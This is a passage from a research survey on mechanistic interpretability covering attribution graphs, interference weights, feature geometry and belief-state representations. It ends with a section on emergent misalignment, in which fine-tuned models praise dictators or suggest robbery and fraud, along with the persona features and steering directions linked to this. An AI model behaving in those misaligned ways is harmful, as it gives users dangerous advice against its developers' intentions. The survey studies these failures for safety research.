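That is too low for the replacement to explain the original, so the researchers adjust it separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention weights, the scale ρ that each normalisation divides by, and the difference between each MLP's real output and the features' reconstruction of it. They then treat the attention weights and scales as constants, and each difference as an error node, a fixed vector that adds back what the features missed at that layer and position.

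The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model on that prompt. This match is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the features are right. Even if the transcoder's features never became active, the error nodes would supply every MLP's entire output and the match would still be exact.

The graph's edges are the direct effects within this local model. An edge from feature s to a later feature t has the value

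A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into t, including those from token embeddings and error nodes, sum to t's input. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node stops there. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. The researchers therefore prune the graph, typically removing nine nodes in ten at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour it explained.

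### Why the edges add up

The graph extends the additive formula for logits to every feature in the network and shows every step of a relay, not just the last.

This works because the researchers have frozen the parts that change between prompts. An attention head multiplies the information at each position by an attention weight, and both depend on the prompt. Their product is not additive when both vary, but it is additive in one when the other is held constant.

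A case with two tokens shows what this leaves out. Suppose a text has mentioned Aunt Sally and Cousin Anna and now ends with "Aunt". A head at the last position divides its attention between "Sally" and "Anna". If it attended only to "Sally", it would add 5 to the margin, the logit of "Sally" minus the logit of "Anna". If it attended only to "Anna", it would subtract 5. Let q be the activation of a feature at the last position for "an aunt's name comes next", and k the activation of a feature on "Sally" for "the name of an aunt". The head gives "Sally" a score of qk and "Anna" a score of 0, and converts the scores into weights. The weight on "Sally" is

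p = exp(qk) / (exp(qk) + 1)

and the head adds 5p − 5(1 − p) to the margin. With q = k = 2, p is 0.98 and the margin is 4.8.

The attribution graph holds the attention weights fixed at 0.98 and 0.02. It has an edge of 4.9 from "Sally" and one of −0.1 from "Anna", which add up to the correct margin of 4.8. Assuming that q and k affect only the attention weights, neither has an edge to the answer, even though removing either would make the head divide its attention equally and reduce the margin to zero.

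| Features present | Actual weight on "Sally" | Actual margin | Margin with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both q and k | 0.98 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Only k | 0.5 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Only q | 0.5 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 | 4.8 |

In the real head, the interaction term for q and k is 4.8 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4.8, so the effect requires both. In the frozen version, the term is 4.8 − 4.8 − 4.8 + 4.8 = 0. If the text had mentioned Aunt Anna and Cousin Sally instead, the head would favour "Anna" by the same margin, and the graph for that prompt would also be exact. The two graphs would differ only in their frozen attention weights, and neither graph explains those weights.

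Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away. In one of their examples, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it, which is the interesting part of the computation.

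The only nonlinearity left in the local model is the threshold on each feature. Removing one input may push a feature below its threshold, which switches it off and removes its effects on later features. So although the graph is additive at each step, the effect of removing several features together may not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Haiku. When they gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

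The researchers grouped features with related meanings by hand into what they call supernodes. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features that raise the logit of "Austin". "Capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which also supports the "say Austin" features. The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips the "Texas" step.

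The researchers tested this account in the original model, using groups they had chosen before measuring any effects. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

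Replacing Texas with California gives the best evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce Sacramento. Some other results were less informative. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a test of one feature's direct effect on another is almost bound to succeed when attention is frozen, since it uses the same fixed weights as the edge. The more informative tests are whether the effect continues through later features and whether the output changes. To change the output, the researchers often had to set features to a negative multiple of their normal value, a larger disturbance than ablation. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

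Haiku's arithmetic gave a more exact test. A feature whose input is a sum cannot recognise every pair of numbers with a given total in one step. Suppose the numbers x and y contribute f(x) + g(y) to its input. Then

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

With a threshold of zero, if the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right is positive too. The feature is then active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found features that respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. These help activate features for a total ending in 5, while a parallel path estimates the total's approximate size.

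When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the size of the total, but it did not predict the exact answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark, working concurrently, started from the geometry of number representations and found evidence of a clock algorithm like the one in modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues regard their own features as high- and low-precision versions of the clock algorithm, though some, such as a feature for numbers that begin with 95, do not fit a wave-based description.

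### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Even a successful graph covers only a small part of what the model does.

The error nodes give a more objective measure. The 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". In its graph for this prompt, about 80% of the input to the important nodes came from features and tokens, and the rest came from errors. Only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt. The second figure is lower because a path can meet an error at each step. If a fifth of every node's input came from errors, 64% of the influence would remain after two steps and 41% after four.

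Cross-layer features help by shortening the paths. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the score for the same prompt fell from 61% to 37%. But shorter paths may also hide something the original model does. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph reduced the chain of Copenhagen features to features in the first layer. If the original model relies on this reinforcement, the simpler graph reaches the right answer through a different mechanism.

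The method fails entirely on some prompts. In one, a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though suppressing a feature can produce a behaviour. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names turn them off. A graph of a confident answer about Michael Jordan would not show the "can't answer" features unless a researcher already knew to add them.

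To check the graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The effect sizes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predictions. In a separate test, they perturbed the original and local models in the same way. The resulting changes in activations pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the match grew worse over further layers. They froze attention in both models, so this test could not detect an interaction like the one between q and k. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems.

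### Tracing the attention weights

The interaction that freezing removes is still recoverable from the features and the weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head computes for two positions before converting scores into weights. If the residual stream at the attending position is a sum of features Σ aᵢuᵢ, and at the other position Σ bⱼuⱼ, the score is

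Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (uᵢᵀ W uⱼ)

plus terms for errors and biases, where W is a matrix that depends only on the head's weights. Every term belongs to a pair of features, one from each position. In the two-token example there is a single term, qk = 4, which is what the attribution graph lacked. The researchers also calculate how much of each edge every head carries, so that they know which heads' scores to examine.

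For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads scored "Sally" highly because it was a name and because it was the name of an aunt. When the researchers suppressed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name in these heads' scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts. They had to do this in 3% to 10% of all heads. They suspect that other heads compensated for the change (self-repair), because fewer than half as many heads were enough when they froze the attention of the rest.

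Asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku answers yes. The researchers found attention heads whose scores rise when the two concepts fit together, as yellow and banana do, and others whose scores rise when they clash. They had expected Haiku to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' inputs changed the answer to "No". The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. These heads respond to the relation between two features, so studying either feature alone would not explain the answer.

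The method has drawbacks. A hundred active features at each of two positions make 10,000 pairs for every head, and the number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this exponential growth by placing a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the edges through MLPs are then no longer linear, which loses some of the additivity that transcoders provided. The method also explains only the attention scores, not the final attention weights, which depend on the scores at all positions. Kamath and colleagues present case studies but do not count how many more prompts the method makes intelligible.

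Other researchers are trying to describe attention in general. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) proposes describing attention features with rules, because labels based on examples are subjective and often incomplete. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for studying attention heads, modelled on displays that show when a feature is active across a wide range of text.

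### Connections that hold for every prompt

Single-prompt graphs are hard to combine into an account of the whole model, partly because different features may perform the same function on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

A more direct approach is to read the connections from the weights. The part of each edge that goes through the residual stream without passing through an attention head is the source feature's activation multiplied by a virtual weight, which is the same for every prompt. The virtual weight is the dot product of what the source adds to the stream, per unit of activation, before the target's layer and the vector the target uses to read the stream.

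Many virtual weights have no function. Suppose a network has to pass on three features unchanged but has only two dimensions to hold them. It can place them 120° apart in a plane. Each feature's dot product with itself is then 1, as required, but its dot product with each of the others is −½. These unwanted connections are called interference weights. If one feature is active, the other two receive −½, which a ReLU turns into zero. The interference does harm only when two features are active together, because each then comes out at ½ instead of 1. Interference weights arise because the features share dimensions, so finding the right features does not remove them.

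Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied single prompts mainly to avoid this problem. On a single prompt, most features are inactive, so their connections can be ignored. In an informal experiment, they trained small networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks trained from different random starts had the same useful connections but unrelated interference weights. In a more realistic version, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small weights would not separate the two kinds.

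The most direct test is to remove each weight and see whether the model gets worse. For 30 million features this would mean testing hundreds of trillions of pairs. Ameisen and colleagues use a cheaper substitute, which multiplies the virtual weight V by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

V · E[a(s)a(t)] / E[a(t)]

where E is the average over many tokens. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this moved many unrelated concepts down the list of connections and left more that made sense. But it misses inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two never occur together, and the formula gives their connection a value of zero however important it is. The researchers had more success when they kept only features that were active on addition problems. Most of the remaining connections then made arithmetical sense across the full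 range of two-digit sums.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study from 2026, measured these weights in a trained transformer with one layer and no normalisation. Written as connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, its 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights. The study measures a weight's effectiveness as

½ E[Varₚ(c)]

where c lists the weight's contributions to the logits and the variance uses the model's output probabilities p. Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect on the output, and the formula accordingly gives it a value of zero. Helpfulness is measured separately, as the increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed.

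One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight is harmful, but it is only about a thousandth as effective as the strongest weights from the same token. The direct path gave its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION", while "E" was the only continuation that all three scored fairly highly. The contributions to the logits add up exactly here, but only their sum gives the correct answer, as with the neurons in modular addition.

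Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, or about a 1% drop in the probability of the correct token on average. Removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats, or about a 10% drop. The study removed these weights together, so the result shows that they do little even as a group while the others remain, but not that they are harmless on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, and are not fully convinced that safety researchers can ignore these weights.

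The pruned model is still too large to read. The remaining 15% of weights come to about 50 million, roughly 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. Many of these weights are useful, but the study suggests that a different set of features might need fewer connections.

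## Counting characters along a curve in activation space

Features can be arranged in ways that a list of them doesn't show. The days of the week are the simplest known example. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models' activations for the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. Someone with only a list of seven features, one per day, could tell which day a model was representing but not which days were neighbours.

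The order matters for computation. When the days of the week are arranged in order on a circle, "two days later" is the same rotation from any starting day, about 103°, as in modular addition. If the days were seven unrelated features, the model would need a separate rule for each one.

### Seven days on a circle

Engels and colleagues found the circle with ordinary sparse autoencoders. They grouped a dictionary's features by how closely their directions aligned, then examined the activations each group could reconstruct. To distinguish a true two-dimensional feature from two simple ones, they called a feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into independent parts, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, like breeds of dog. A circle does not split either way, because knowing one coordinate always narrows the other to two values. Of 1,000 groups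 in GPT-2, the group for days ranked ninth on a combined score for irreducibility, the group for years 15th and the group for months 28th.

To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then moved the day's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation. When they tried points throughout the circle's plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

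A model that has a circle does not necessarily calculate with it. GPT-2 has one too, but got only 8 of the 49 right, about what guessing would give. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) also cites a study by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using base-10 addition instead.

Gupta and colleagues mainly dispute that the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggests that position on the circle also encodes the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the time the model predicted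 by at most about a minute, while an equally large move in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

The space between the days seems to be mostly empty. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of them. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted all seven days together without rotating the circle. When the researchers moved the activation round the circle at a constant speed in an early layer, the activations in later layers changed little near each day and rapidly in between. They conclude that the model has seven states arranged in a circle. They caution that part of the step-like response comes from the days' names in the output, and that weekdays are already a discrete concept.

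### How Haiku keeps count

A better candidate for a continuous shape comes from a task with many closely spaced values. Some documents, such as old emails and court rulings, break every line before it exceeds a fixed width. To continue one, a language model has to predict where the breaks go, although it receives only tokens and not an image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In its main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

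The researchers first used an attribution graph to identify features for the number of characters so far, the width of the previous line and the space remaining. They then wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and measured how each feature's activation varied with the count. The activations of ten features rose and fell smoothly. One, for example, was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two were active at once, and the ranges were wider at higher counts.

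The pattern suggested that the features marked positions along a continuum. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation in these averages. When they rebuilt the averages from the ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

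A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable, and it uses far fewer than the 150 dimensions needed to give each count its own. A straight line would be simpler, and a linear fit does predict the count well (R² = 0.985). But 150 positions on a line would be hard to tell apart unless the vectors for the largest counts were very long, and the normalisation before each layer discards length. The bending also makes the similarity between two counts fall below zero and then rise again as the counts get further apart. The researchers reproduced these ripples by placing 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest.

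Erasing the six-dimensional subspace in one early layer hurt the prediction of line breaks much more than the prediction of other tokens. In a finer test, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the true character count and added the average for a different count. Doing this only within the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

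### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the width of earlier lines along a similar curve, at the tokens that mark the line breaks. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the two. A simplified version, with both curves as plain circles, shows how. Let a count i lie at the angle iθ and a width k at kθ, and suppose the head turns the count forward by εθ before comparing them. The attention score is then proportional to

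cos((k − i − ε)θ)

which is highest when k − i = ε, that is, when ε characters remain. A count of 45 in a 50-character line gets the same score as a count of 75 in an 80-character line, so one rotation serves every width. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the head could only multiply them, and the product would have no peak where the count nears the width.

The weights of the real heads fit this account. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After the boundary head's weights transform them, the highest cosine similarity is nearly 1, and it occurs when the width is slightly larger than the count. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

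A single boundary head cannot measure the remaining space, because its response rises to a peak and falls again. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues examined gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Two other heads in that layer have different offsets. If one head peaked at 11 characters and another at 8, with each response symmetric around its peak, the first would give the same output for 5 and 17, and the second would give the same output for 5 and 11. The two outputs together would distinguish all three numbers.

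Each head's outputs lie close to a straight line because the head mostly adds varying amounts of the same vector. The three heads' outputs sum to a two-dimensional curve on which the distances are evenly spaced. Although the vectors add exactly, the resolution of the sum is not the sum of the three heads' separate resolutions.

The model computes the count itself in a similar way. Five heads in the first layer each produce a rough estimate, based on how many tokens have passed since the line break and whether those tokens are longer than average. The sum of these estimates predicts the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding heads from the second layer, for a total of eleven, raises the R² to 0.97.

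To decide whether the next word fits, the model has to compare the word's length with the space left on the line. Late in the network, these two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. The researchers drew such a boundary from average activations in three dimensions and tested it on real text. The boundary correctly ranked a place where the line should break above one where it should not 91% of the time. The rest of the mechanism is less clear, especially for words of several tokens.

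Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in listings of code changes, where it marks a place to start counting. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium prompt, without changing the length of the line, drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. Strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to change the prediction more.

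### Two descriptions of one mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues call the features and the curve dual descriptions of the same object. Both account for the model's count and predict that changing it will move the line break. The "@@" experiment doesn't favour either, since its result depends on where the heads attend. The geometry led the researchers to one prediction that the list of features had not suggested. After finding the first boundary head, they reasoned that a single head could not produce a curved output, so there must be others, which they then found.

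The paper does not measure the length of either description, and the curve is not obviously shorter. Listing the curve point by point takes 150 × 6 = 900 numbers, whereas ten feature directions in the same subspace take 60, plus a rule for when each is active. The geometry does more to shorten the description of what the model does with the count. A feature description needs an entry for every pair of a count feature and a width feature in every boundary head, such as a count of 35 to 50 with a previous line of 40 to 60. The geometric description replaces each head's table of entries with a rotation and an offset. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra detail in the feature description a "complexity tax".

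One can reconstruct the curve from the features, with a small error, given their directions and activations as well as their labels. Deriving the features from the curve is less certain, because one can divide a curve in many places. But the division is not arbitrary, because similar features appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, with some splitting by line width.

The harder step was finding which ten of the dictionary's 10 million features belonged together. The researchers first had to think of character count as a variable, then sort the features by it. They had started the project without features and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent separately. They found the curve through the features, then used it to explain why the features overlapped as they did. They had no geometric description of how the model chooses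 the next word, and relied on features alone for that part.

### A fractal predicted from the data

Gurnee and colleagues found their curve by looking inside a trained model. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, instead calculated a shape from the training data and then looked for it. Their data came from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. A predictor receives only the tokens, so to predict well it has to track the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities are called its belief.

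One example repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit. An observer who doesn't know where in the pattern the sequence starts gives each position a probability of ⅓. If the first token is 1, it came from either the fixed 1, which always produces a 1, or the random bit, which does so half the time. The odds are therefore two to one that it was the fixed 1, in which case the random bit comes next.

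| Tokens so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |

The general rule is

η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)

where η is the list of probabilities before the new token, and each entry of the matrix T gives the probability of emitting that token while moving from one particular state to another. In three of the table's rows, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the beliefs differ and so do the predictions for the token after that. A model that discarded the difference would make worse predictions later.

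With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. The example above has only a few beliefs, but a process called Mess3 has infinitely many, and they form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its final residual stream to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in a two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional stream. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points fell in the middle of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

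Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. There are 36 possible beliefs about the process's state, and many of them imply the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues could not recover the beliefs from any single layer, but they could from the combined activations of all the layers. The distances between beliefs in the network closely matched the theoretical distances (R² = 0.95). Next-token predictions explained the network's distances much less well (R² = 0.31).

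Researchers who studied this network layer by layer would have missed the pattern, although the layers' activations together contain all of it. Shai and colleagues found it because they knew the process that generated the data. They did not show how the network updates its beliefs, or that it uses the pattern. A hand-built transformer solves the second task without a linear pattern, so good prediction does not require one.

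Later studies have begun to fill these gaps. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs, which connects the geometry to a component that circuit analysis can study. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained a transformer on two processes that influence each other. A linear map from the activations after the last layer recovered the belief about each process with an R² of at least 0.992. Keeping two beliefs separate can save a lot of space. For two processes with three states each, separate beliefs take four numbers instead of the eight needed for a belief about every combination of states.

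Belief patterns also appear in ordinary language models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) prompted existing models, including Qwen3.5-9B, with only tokens from a hidden Markov model. Linear maps from the activations recovered the beliefs better than they recovered random or shuffled ones. For every process except Mess3, the activations also predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did. However, a map fitted to one version of a process worked poorly on a version with very different probabilities.

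*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used text closer to real language. One model wrote text while a hidden variable steered it through eight states arranged in a ring, and a second model trained on that text. The second model's activations contained a noisy version of the correct belief about the hidden state. But a control model that had seen the eight states equally often, without the ring's rule for moving between them, scored only about 0.08 lower in R². Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current state in the text rather than from knowing which states follow which.

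### Would better dictionaries find the shapes?

A defender of features can reply that all these shapes are missing from the list only because the dictionary is the wrong kind. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each feature one direction and one number. Engels and colleagues propose that activations are instead sums of the form

h = Σ Vᵢfᵢ

where fᵢ is a short list of numbers and Vᵢ places it in its own small subspace. The weekday circle would then be a single feature with two numbers, and the character count one with six.

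*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that ordinary sparse autoencoders represent curved structures. In capture, the best case, a small fixed group of features spans the whole curve and is active at every point on it. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch. Dilution lies between the two, with many overlapping features and no small group that covers the whole curve. In a test with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, the autoencoders came closer to capture when they used about four features at a time than with fewer or more.

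In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the five types of autoencoder tested achieved capture. Adding features kept improving reconstruction well past the number of dimensions each shape needed. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some features that were active for years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade. The features preserved the shape jointly, but no single feature revealed it.

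Bhalla and colleagues then tried to find which features belong to the same shape, using the equation for the Ising magnet. They treated each feature as a spin that is up when the feature is active, and estimated the couplings that best explained which features were active together. Features that together span a shape get positive couplings, and features that cover separate stretches of it get negative ones because they are rarely active together. Strong couplings of either sign therefore indicate a group. The method recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not separate the groups in this test. Bhalla and colleagues call their method a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the couplings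 less clear.

These results show that ordinary dictionaries fragment curved structures, but they do not test the defender's proposal, because every feature in the trained dictionaries had only one direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect support for features with more than one direction. It cites a finding that autoencoders trained separately on the same model learn different features, but that the subspaces those features occupy recur. A dictionary of subspaces might therefore be more stable. It would also shorten the account of the boundary heads, because a single matrix between the count feature and the width feature would replace the table of pairs.

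Identifying a subspace still does not determine the shape inside it. The plane that contains the weekdays is the same whether the days form a continuous ring or seven separate points, and Gupta and colleagues needed interventions and natural text to tell which. Researchers would also have to work out what positions in the subspace mean, as Gurnee and colleagues did by sorting activations by character count. A dictionary trained on one layer, whatever the size of its features, could not contain the 36 beliefs that Shai and colleagues found only by joining all the layers. A dictionary trained on several layers might find them, though nobody has yet shown this for belief states.

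## Emergent misalignment, a change that appears across unrelated behaviours

The curve for character counts represents one quantity that a model uses for one task. Researchers have also found variables that affect a model's answers to largely unrelated questions. This work began in 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Although these examples were all about code, the model afterwards sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other things. They called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend, and "emergent" here means only that nobody had trained the model to behave this way outside programming.

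A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the resulting rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse such requests.

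In the most informative control, Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. Fine-tuning on this version caused much less broad misalignment, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. The educational framing may not reduce misalignment in every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model, the models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

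### Persona features in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect is not specific to code. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, but the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

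They then looked for the internal change with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features for GPT-4o's middle layer. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that had increased the most. Next they steered the original model with each of these, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction v to the activation h at every token:

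h′ = h + cv

They adjusted the strength c so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and selected the ten features that most increased misalignment. Subtracting the same directions from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character. Most of the other features relate to sarcasm or satire, such as deliberately terrible advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to represent many kinds of character during its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters that make such advice more likely, which strengthens their other habits too.

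Among the models examined, the increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activation rose even when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. But the feature does not control all bad behaviour. Steering with it produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. Models trained on different bad data also behaved badly in different ways, and no model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the pattern produced by steering with any one feature.

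The study selected its features by their effect on the same 44 questions it used for its main measurements, so those measurements could exaggerate how well the features work. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which adapts this procedure to prevent emergent misalignment, uses those questions only to find features and evaluates them on a separate set.

Misalignment was also easy to reverse. In a model trained on insecure code, 35 steps of further training on secure code reduced the misalignment rate to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick reversals. Its experiments also showed almost immediate realignment at first, but most of the effect came from a difference in the length of the training answers. The paper found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment.

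### How general is the direction?

At about the same time, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a misalignment direction without a sparse autoencoder. They used open models that Turner and colleagues had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. The direction is a simple difference:

v = average activation on misaligned answers − average activation on aligned answers

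According to the summary by Wang and colleagues, adding v to an aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating v from several separately fine-tuned models made them more aligned. If v is scaled to length 1, ablating it means replacing h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The number h·v is a macro-variable, a weighted sum of the thousands of entries in the residual stream. It also seems to be part of the mechanism, because changing it changes what the model writes.

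Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that all these models share one direction. Soligo and colleagues had reported cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between the directions from different models. Li and colleagues found a similar value, 0.77, between the directions from a version of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on medical advice and one trained on financial advice. But the direction from a version trained on insecure code was nearly perpendicular to the medical one, with a similarity of −0.04. They then ablated each direction from the medical model.

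| Direction ablated from the medical model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| Its own | 1.30% |
| The one from the insecure-code model | 15.28% |

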